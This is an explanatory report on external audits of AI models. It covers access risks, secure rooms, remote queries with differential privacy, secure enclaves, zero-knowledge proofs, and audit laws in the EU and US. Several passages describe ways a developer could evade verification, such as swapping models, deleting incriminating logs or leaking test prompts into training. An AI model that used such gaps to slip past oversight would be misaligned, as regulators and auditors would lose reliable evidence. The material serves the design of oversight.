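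How much protection an account needs depends on what the auditor can do with it. Hurel and colleagues match eight kinds of access with the security risks each creates. They rate a risk as high if the access is a main way to carry out an attack that would otherwise be much harder. The table shows the risks rated high and some of the safeguards they suggest for them.

| Kind of access | Risks rated high | Suggested safeguards |
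|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Bypassing the model's safeguards | A time limit on attack testing, rules for reporting faults |
| Reading weights and activations | Theft of the model, accidental exposure | Enclaves, systems that block export, review of session logs |
| Changing weights and activations | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, harmful use, access that outlasts the audit | Isolated fine-tuning, vetting of evaluators, logins that expire |
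| Training data | Reconstruction of the company's methods, accidental exposure | Differential privacy, need-to-know approval, a ban on logging data for distillation |
| The company's tests and results | Accidental exposure | Secure handling systems, security training |
| Tools and connected systems | Access that outlasts the audit | Logins that expire, a search for dormant accounts |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen logins, access that outlasts the audit | Hardware security keys, monitoring for unusual activity |

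The eighth kind, access to settings such as the model's standing instructions, has no high rating.

Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical safeguard, while evaluators share responsibility for nearly all the procedures and contracts. This is practical because the developer owns the servers, but the company under audit then builds and runs the system the audit depends on. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on common terms for levels of access and on standards for granting and revoking it, and to revise the risk ratings as evidence from real evaluations comes in.

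The framework mostly protects the developer, but evaluators also need to keep their test prompts secret. Every prompt sent over an ordinary interface reaches the company in readable form. If the company later trains a model on those prompts, even by accident, the model's high scores on the same test will mean little. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. A company can promise not to log the prompts, but the evaluator usually cannot check that it has kept the promise.

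The evaluator also cannot be sure which model is answering. They can partly check this by sending the same prompts every day and comparing the word probabilities. A sudden change suggests the company has switched models. If nothing changes, the company may still have supplied the wrong model from the start.

### Secure rooms and company devices

An interface is a poor way to study source code, meeting minutes or thousands of transcripts, because the auditor needs to browse them. Auditors can instead inspect the material in a secure room, as the publishers' inspectors did in the New York Times case, and take away only notes and approved extracts.

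A company-issued laptop can serve a similar purpose, as in OpenAI's pilot with Transluce. The company can restrict the laptop to connecting only to its own systems and block copying and printing. Outside a supervised room, however, the auditor could still photograph the screen.

Rooms and devices suit open-ended investigations because the auditor can follow a lead from one file to the next. They protect training methods less well, since the auditor will remember what they read. The company also controls the computer, so it decides which files a search can find. The auditor can check for missing files by searching for documents they already know about, such as an email an employee mentioned in an interview. If the email is missing, other files may be too.

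In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluations "the preferred but currently unfeasible format". METR's work inside Anthropic has since shown that they are feasible for at least one company.

### Remote queries

In a remote query, the auditor's code goes to the data. OpenMined, a non-profit founded in 2017, develops PySyft, an open-source program for this purpose. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes PySyft as the core of OpenMined's system, which lets researchers propose questions about data from a distance. An auditor who wanted to know whether a website recommended well-paid jobs to men more often than to women would proceed roughly as follows:

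1. The company keeps the real records on its server and publishes mock data, which has the same columns and format but invented contents.
2. The auditor writes code to compare the two groups and tests it on the mock data.
3. The auditor submits the code, with rules on how it may use the real data and who may see the answer.
4. The company reads the code and approves or rejects it.
5. The server runs the approved code on the real records and releases only the answer.

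LinkedIn and the video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers study their recommendation algorithms with PySyft. The project was part of the Christchurch Call, an initiative by governments and technology companies against violent extremist content online. According to OpenDP, which develops privacy software, LinkedIn opened about 70 million rows of data to remote queries. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the researchers also used OpenDP's software to protect individual users' privacy in the results.

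The company has to read submitted code carefully. A program that seems to calculate an average could, for example, hide someone's name in the last few decimal places. Rounding the answers before release makes it harder to hide data this way. The auditor has to trust the company to run the code on the real and complete data. The auditor must also reveal each question before getting an answer, so the company learns what they suspect and can reject an awkward question. Mock data won't contain oddities that nobody thought to imitate, so code that worked on it may fail or give misleading results on the real records.

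Answers to an auditor's questions can expose people even if no record leaves the server. Suppose an auditor asks how many chatbot users in a city discussed their debts, and the answer is 41. The auditor then asks the same question but excludes midwives, and the answer is 40. If only one midwife in the city uses the chatbot, the auditor knows she discussed her debts.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. A method *M* meets the standard if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one person's data, and for any set *S* of possible answers,

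Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. At ε = 0.1, including one person's data can raise the probability of any answer by at most about 10.5%, so an answer of 40 or 41 reveals very little about the midwife. When each person can change a count by at most one, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is about 14 here.

The cost in accuracy depends on how many people the answer covers. If an auditor compares selection rates in two groups of *n* people each, the noise adds an error to the gap with a standard deviation of

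2 / (εn).

With 5,000 people per group and ε = 0.1, the privacy noise is 0.004. Sampling error is already 0.01 if the tool selects about half of the applicants, so the noise raises the total error only to about 0.011. With 50 people per group, the noise is 0.4, which makes the answer useless. Privacy losses also add up, so after 20 answers at ε = 0.1 about the same people, the total ε is 2, and the company may refuse further questions.

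Differential privacy therefore works much better for fairness audits of large groups than for searches for rare failures. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice to three users out of a million, noise of 14 in the count would hide all three. An auditor looking for such cases would normally need to read transcripts under a confidentiality agreement.

### How an enclave works

With an interface, a room or a remote query, the auditor relies on the company to run the right model or use the right data. A secure enclave replaces much of that trust with trust in a chip. It can also keep the auditor's tests from the company. A typical evaluation works like this:

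1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. The owner of the computer never learns the secret key.
2. As the enclave starts, the chip calculates a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash.
3. The company and the auditor each send the enclave a new random number. The enclave returns a report that contains the software hashes, the random number and a temporary public key, all under the chip's signature. This report is the attestation, and the random number proves that it is not an old one.
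4. Both sides check the signature and compare the hashes with the values they expect. If the software is open source and always builds to an identical file, they can build it themselves to find those values.
5. The company encrypts the model and the auditor encrypts the tests, so that only the enclave can read them.
6. The enclave decrypts both and runs the tests. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so the computer's owner sees only scrambled data.
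7. The enclave releases the result, with a signed statement that links it to the hashes of the model and the tests. It then deletes its contents and shuts down.

The signature proves which software ran, but not that the software was safe. A program that secretly emailed the tests to the company would also produce a valid signature, so both sides have to read the code or rely on someone who has.

### Costs and the first pilots

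In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that also lets customers check the result. The enclave publishes its signed statement in a public log. The company later runs the model for customers in another enclave, which loads only a model whose hash matches the log. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the model and its audit score. A customer who gets a harmful reply could take it and the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

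The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on Amazon's enclaves. The enclaves could not use the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models, so they used ordinary processors and compressed the model to save memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct answers on general knowledge |
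|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, no enclave, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself reduced speed by only 10%, but it needed a larger rented computer, which more than doubled the cost. Compared with the GPU, the enclave was about 48 times as expensive and took about 110 times as long. An audit with 3,000 transcripts of 500 tokens each would cost $87 in the enclave and $1.80 on the GPU. That cost is trivial, but the run would take more than nine days instead of two hours, and some evaluators have had only a week with a model. Evaluators could shorten the run by renting several enclaves at once. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

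Compression also weakens the audit, because the enclave can prove that the compressed model came from the original but not that the two behave alike. In this test, the compressed model scored lower on knowledge, though the two models gave toxic answers at similar rates, 2.4% and 2.6%. If a compressed model only just passes a safety test, the company should not claim that the full model would pass too.

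Enclaves with GPUs already exist, and in 2024 OpenMined tried one with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the UK AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the partners used stand-ins for their real secrets: GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows from a set of biology questions. Preparing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds of that time.

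In that pilot, both sides could read all the code, including the model's architecture. A leading developer would want to hide at least part of the program that runs its model, but hidden code could copy the auditor's tests. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting the company black out the secret parts if a checking program confirms that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Most of these functions are public and do simple things, such as adding tables of numbers, and the company's secret is how it combines them.

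### The Gemini evaluations

In August 2026, Google announced the first evaluations in which a company and outside evaluators used an enclave to protect real secrets from each other. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that the evaluators could not see the weights of the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and that Google could not see the evaluators' prompts.

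The first evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit research institute whose staff include Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. It used prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI staff decrypted and graded the answers themselves. Singapore's AI safety institute then tested the model with its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither Google DeepMind nor the evaluators had to hand over their secrets, whereas one side had always had to in earlier evaluations.

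The technical report is more cautious than the announcements. Google could not remove all its proprietary code in time, so the evaluators could not inspect everything and the approved list was incomplete. Trask and colleagues say AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get identical hashes, because Google's build process uses private signing keys.

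Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, which is the most awkward gap. Enclaves normally protect their users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not conspire, but here the cloud provider was also the company under test. AVERI was much better protected than it would have been over an ordinary interface, since Google would have had to cheat deliberately to read the prompts. But it still had to trust Google more than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests. The 2024 pilot was better in this respect because it ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA, which verified the enclave, were not parties to the evaluation.

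Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method and not about Gemini's safety. They also did not measure how much the enclave slowed the model, and instead cite a 2023 figure from NVIDIA of less than 5%.

Larger models will be harder to test this way. The Gemini pilot used a single NVIDIA chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each would need at least 25 such chips just to hold its weights, and the enclave would have to protect the traffic between them. OpenMined and its partners warned after the 2024 pilot that the timing of that traffic could reveal something about the model's design. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

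Enclaves also depend on chips without serious flaws, and researchers have found several ways to attack them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from different makers. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose three types of chip each have an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw. Someone who wanted to forge the same result on all three would need all three to be flawed, and the chance of that is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000. But a thief needs only one flawed chip to steal the model or the tests, and the chance of at least one is

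1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%.

An auditor who mainly fears a false result should want several types of chip, while a company that mainly fears theft should want one.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A company can also prove some things about a model without sending it anywhere, even in encrypted form. It starts with a cryptographic commitment. The company calculates a hash of a file, such as the model's weights, together with a long random number, and publishes the result:

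c = H(file, random number).

In practice, nobody can work out the file from *c*, and the company cannot find another file that gives the same *c*. The random number prevents outsiders from checking guesses about the contents of a simple file against *c*. If the company later shows an auditor the file and the random number, the auditor can repeat the calculation and confirm that the file is the same.

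With a zero-knowledge proof, the company never has to show the file. Suppose an auditor wants to know the gap between two groups' selection rates, which a function *F* calculates from a dataset *D* and a model's weights *W*. The company publishes commitments to *D* and *W*, the answer *y*, and a proof that the committed files satisfy

W = Train(D) and F(D, W) = y.

The auditor learns *y* but nothing else about the data or the weights.

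It may seem impossible to check a calculation without seeing the numbers. Part of the explanation is that checking can be much easier than calculating. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose someone claims that A × B = C, where each table has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes 512 billion steps. A checker can instead pick a random list of numbers *r* and test whether

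A(Br) = Cr.

This takes only 192 million steps, and if *C* is wrong, the test will almost certainly fail, provided the checker picks *r* from a large enough range. Zero-knowledge proofs use cryptography to allow similar checks on numbers that stay hidden. The auditor does little work, but the company does far more than it would to run the model normally.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) turned this idea into an audit system called ZkAudit, which has four steps:

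1. The company publishes commitments to its training data and its final weights.
2. It proves that training on that data produced those weights. The random choices in training come from a public source, so the company cannot pick an order for the data that suits it.
3. The auditor sends a function to calculate from the data, the weights or both.
4. The company returns the answer with a proof, which also shows that it used the same weights as in the second step.

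ZkAudit has two main weaknesses. It reveals the model's architecture, which many companies treat as a secret, and it cannot detect tampering with the training data that happened before the company committed to that data.

Its second step, proving how the model was trained, is also the hardest to carry out for a large model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes training as far more complex to prove than a model's answer to one input, because training runs for a long time and often includes random choices. Confidential-PROFITT, a system in the survey, proves that a company trained a model under fairness rules, but it works only for decision trees, which are simple chains of questions. For large language models, even proving the answers alone is difficult. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their enclaves. For models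 with tens of billions of parameters, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls producing them "computationally prohibitive".

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties want to trust only cryptography and keep evidence that others can recheck. It recommends enclaves if the parties are willing to trust the hardware, and checking a sample of results if a system produces them continuously.

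A small hiring or credit model is therefore a more realistic candidate for such proofs than a chatbot. A proof would tie each answer to the committed model and the auditor's input. This would prevent the answer-swapping that Goyal and colleagues could not detect from yes-or-no outputs.

### What a valid result leaves open

If a company claims that it tested a model before any employee used it, an enclave could show that a model with a particular hash got a particular score on a particular test, but not that the employees were using the same model. Schnabl and colleagues' system would show which model they used only if the company ran every copy in an enclave, including the copies its staff used. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the filters, tools and instructions around the model, which can change its behaviour a great deal. The method is easier to apply to a single device. Schnabl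 and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose operator could prove in court after an accident that the model driving it had passed an audit.

None of the five arrangements can guarantee that the company has supplied all the data. For training data, a proof of training would help in principle, because the company could not leave out a collection of pirated books and still show that the remaining data produced the same weights. Chat logs have no such link to the model. If a company deletes every conversation in which its chatbot gave dangerous advice and then commits to the rest, it can produce a valid proof of a false failure rate. To detect the deletion, the auditor would need a separate record, such as the number of requests the company billed to customers.

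A signed score does not show whether the test was good or whether managers understood the result. The auditor has to judge these things by reading transcripts and talking to staff. AVERI's staff graded Gemini's answers themselves, even though an enclave had run the test.

Enclaves and remote queries also make it slow to investigate unexpected results, since the auditor has to write new code and wait for approval before each new question. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing speed. An auditor who does not yet know what is wrong will usually make faster progress in a secure room, and can use an enclave or a proof once there is a specific claim to check.

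## Laws and government agreements that require access

Secure rooms and enclaves only help once a company has agreed to an audit. A law can require the company to allow one, but few laws do. Those that do may give the right of access to a regulator, a university researcher or an auditor the company hires.

| Regime | Who can demand what | How it protects secrets | What the company can object to | If the company refuses |
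|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission: documents, information, access to the model | Duty of confidentiality on officials and their experts | No listed grounds, but it can challenge a fine in court | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody; signatories promise access to outside evaluators | Security conditions set by the company | The model is no riskier than an earlier one, or no qualified evaluator is available | The Commission can use its powers under the AI Act |
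| EU Digital Services Act, research | Vetted researchers, through a national regulator: platform data | Secure facilities, confidentiality terms | It lacks the data, or access would endanger security or trade secrets | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU Digital Services Act, yearly audits | An auditor hired by the platform: all relevant data and premises | Confidential parts stay out of the public report | No listed grounds | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
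| New York City Local Law 144 | Nobody; the employer must obtain an audit | Only a summary is public | The tool falls outside the law's definition | Up to $500 at first, then $500 to $1,500 per violation |
| California SB 53 | The state: incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments | Redaction of public documents | No audit to object to | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | An auditor hired by the developer: "all materials reasonably necessary" | On-site review, limits on notes and copies, redaction | The material is not reasonably necessary | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
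| California SB 813 and AB 1405, Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | – | – | – |
| US executive order, June 2026 | The federal government asks for a month with models before release | The terms are confidential | Anything; the scheme is voluntary | No penalty |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody; six companies promise to hire auditors | Left to each contract | Anything | No penalty |

### The EU's AI Act

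The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document how they trained and tested each model. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for large-scale dangers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The European Commission supervises these models through its AI Office. It can demand the documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, and each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If the documents are not enough, or if the AI Office is investigating a serious risk, it can run its own evaluation of the model. For this, it can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code.

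The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An outside evaluator could therefore examine a model that its developer would rather keep closed, but only on the Commission's behalf and to answer the Commission's questions. The Act gives no such right to evaluators acting on their own concerns about a model.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules for refusing access or supplying misleading information. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. Before making a formal request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company can suggest a safer way to provide the same evidence.

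Everyone who handles the material must protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only what they strictly need, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These protections leave a developer little basis for withholding a document from the Commission because it is secret, but the developer can still argue that the Commission does not need it.

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. National authorities can examine these systems' documentation and training data. They can see the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and after tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. This order is sensible, since Cen and Alur's work suggests that a regulator can measure unequal hiring rates without reading code.

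An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even after the rules apply, most developers of hiring and credit software will assess their own compliance, without a third-party audit.

### External evaluators in the Code of Practice

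The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives outside evaluators a larger role. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

Signatories promise to have qualified, independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own testing. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full assessment, or if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

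The second exception could apply often because few people can do this work. A company can also make the exception more likely to apply by offering terms that good evaluators will not accept. The Commission should therefore ask for the terms the company offered, as well as proof that it searched.

Signatories also promise to give some evaluators free access after release to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission. If evaluators follow certain rules, the company may not sue them or close their accounts over their findings. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These terms come close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but they cover only evaluators the company has accepted under its own published criteria.

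### How researchers get data under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act has the most detailed procedure for resolving disputes over trade secrets. The procedure applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It covers those services' recommendation algorithms and AI features. A stand-alone chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it.

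Researchers have been able to use the full procedure since 29 October 2025. It works as follows:

1. The researcher finds out what data exists from a catalogue that the platform publishes, then applies through an online portal. The application has to explain the project, the data it needs, the funding and the security measures.
2. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, vets the application. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to protect the data. The project must help people understand risks to society in the EU or judge the platform's measures against them.
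3. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base has 80 working days to decide. If it approves the project, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that lists the data, the deadline and the form of access, such as a secure computing environment.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object on two grounds: it does not have the data, or access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.
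5. An objection must include an alternative. The platform has to propose another form of access, or other data that would be good enough for the research.
6. The coordinator has 15 days to accept or reject the change. If the platform still disagrees, it can ask for mediation.
7. The researcher receives access and must later publish the results free of charge.

A researcher who wants to know how often a platform recommends videos about self-harm to teenagers might ask for the scores that its algorithm gave each video, and the platform might object that the scores would reveal its ranking formula. In a voluntary audit, that objection might end the request. Under the Digital Services Act, the platform might offer to let the researcher analyse the scores in a secure room, or to provide the order of the videos without the scores. The order would be enough to count harmful recommendations, but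 if the researcher wanted to find out why the algorithm chose those videos, the coordinator could reject the order alone as insufficient.

This rule is much better than allowing the company to refuse outright, but the regulator's decision, the objection and the reply can together take nearly five months before the company shares any data. That is too late for a model due for release in three weeks. Applicants must also be affiliated with a research organisation, so an ordinary auditing firm cannot use the procedure.

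Designated platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises, answer questions, and not try to influence the result. The auditor cannot have sold the platform related services in the previous year or accept a fee that depends on the findings. If the auditor could not check something, the report must explain why. Regulators receive the full report, but the platform can leave confidential parts out of the public version.

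In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. That case concerned a simpler rule on data that anyone can see on the platform, so it does not show how well the procedure for non-public data works.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires yearly independent bias audits of hiring tools. Employers must publish a summary of each audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law gives auditors no right to data, although vendors often hold data that employers do not.

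In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Most of the other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. An employer can decide that its tool falls outside this definition and publish nothing, and an outsider cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

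Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, had not created an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting data, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also cites the law as a mandate too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

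Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Employers that don't expect an inspection have little reason to press reluctant vendors for data.

### California's SB 53 and the Illinois audit law

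California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, summarise their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. A developer can comply without hiring outside evaluators if it discloses that it used none. New York State's RAISE Act takes a broadly similar approach (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

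Three states passed laws in 2026 that concern outside audits of AI models, but only Illinois requires companies to have one.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A developer that qualifies after that has 90 days to comply. Cooley and Skadden are law firms whose clients may need advice on the new duties, so they have some commercial interest in the subject.

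The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it published under the law. The developer can require the auditor to read the material on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and take no notes or copies.

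Those conditions resemble the inspection rules in the New York Times case, but Illinois has no equivalent of the judge who settles objections. If the auditor asks for staff messages about a failed test and the developer replies that they are not reasonably necessary, the auditor can explain the problem in the report or resign. Either would embarrass the developer, but the auditor would still not have the messages.

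The audit is also limited in scope. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which chiefly means following its own published safety plan. The law requires the plan to cover ten subjects but largely lets the developer decide how strict to be on each. A developer could therefore pass with a lax plan or fail for missing a single step of an ambitious one.

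An auditor could still use this law to check a company's claim that it tested a model before any employee used it. The plan must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the plan. If the test was part of the plan, the auditor would have good grounds to ask for the test logs and the dates staff got access.

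The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It has less freedom to redact than Anthropic had with METR's November report. It can remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. These grounds would seldom cover the dates of a safety test. The developer normally has to describe and justify each redaction.

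The attorney general and the Illinois emergency management agency can ask for the report, but the law entitles them only to a copy with the permitted redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted report the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one. They could have provided for that explicitly, as the EU did for platform audits.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a months-long audit covering company practices costs $1 million or more, so skipping the first audit might be no more expensive than paying for it. The Illinois General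 Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) lists failing to have an audit as a violation, but not withholding material from the auditor. To penalize withholding, the attorney general would probably have to argue that an audit without the necessary material was not the audit the law requires.

### Laws about the auditors

California's two new laws regulate auditors without requiring any company to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how auditors can become "independent verification organisations" and when they lose that status. The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no developer has to use one of these organisations.

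SB 813 may give companies a reason to have their AI systems audited. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the court can consider that the system was audited under a standard the agency identified, although the audit does not decide the case. This rewards careful companies, but it will also reward companies with superficial audits unless the standards are demanding and courts look closely at what the auditors saw.

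The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that worked on the bills, reports that the law bans anyone unregistered from offering or carrying out an AI audit. A ban that broad could affect academics and journalists who test products without permission. An earlier version of the bill defined a "covered audit" much more narrowly, as one that a state statute requires, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

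Virginia's HB 797 only requires a legislative commission to study whether a framework for independent verifiers would be feasible, what it would cost and what other states do. The governor approved it on 8 April 2026 and it took effect on 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) does not commit the state to any licensing scheme, though the Transparency Coalition describes the law as a step towards licensing, which may prove right.

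### Federal proposals and the White House accord

No federal statute gives an outside auditor a general right to examine a frontier model. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives dated June 2026, includes a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that at the end of September Congress was at an impasse over AI and President Trump still opposed federal legislation.

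If Congress passes an audit requirement, it could replace the one in Illinois. The Illinois law lets developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, as long as the federal rules require independent audits that are at least as strict.

The Trump administration has preferred agreements to laws. An executive order signed on 2 June asks developers to give the government a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). The framework behind the order is voluntary and confidential. In September, a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). As long as the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell what the government sees or what it does with the results.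 Independent auditors gain nothing from the order unless the government shares its access with them.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. They agreed to set up internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

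The accord set no dates, so the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. Semafor described the accord as nonbinding in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each is also to announce by then how it will introduce its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date.

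Stan notes that there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, even if the auditor did not see a model until summer. The board committee may meet before the auditor has anything to report, since a month is very little time to negotiate access and examine a company. The published commitments do not specify which records or models the auditor will see. OpenAI has already presented its November pilots as meeting the accord, which suggests even a narrow assignment may count.

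Avani Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, criticises the accord for not specifying who may audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so it would benefit from the stricter qualifications she recommends, but her description of the gap is correct. Her remedy is more debatable, because accreditation could favour established assurance firms over the small non-profits that do most of the testing of advanced models.

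### Should access be compulsory?

Voluntary access has so far produced results sooner than legal requirements have. METR published its findings from inside Anthropic about 14 months before Illinois can require its first audit. METR also had access to internal tools and unreleased test scores that a cautious lawyer might not consider "reasonably necessary" for a compliance audit. Companies and evaluators can change a private agreement that isn't working within days, while legislators may need years to amend a statute.

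However, the companies that volunteer for audits may not be the ones that most need them, and they can set limits. When Apollo Research objected to the scope of its work at OpenAI, it could complain in public or leave. Under a rule like the one in the Digital Services Act, OpenAI would have had to justify its refusal and offer an alternative good enough to answer the agreed questions.

Internal controls are also a poor substitute when managers are in a hurry. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, told NPR that Americans bear the consequences of AI developers' unsafe decisions, and that only legal liability, regulation and less of a race between companies can reduce the risks. A legal duty to allow audits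 would at least stop a company from gaining time on its rivals by refusing one.

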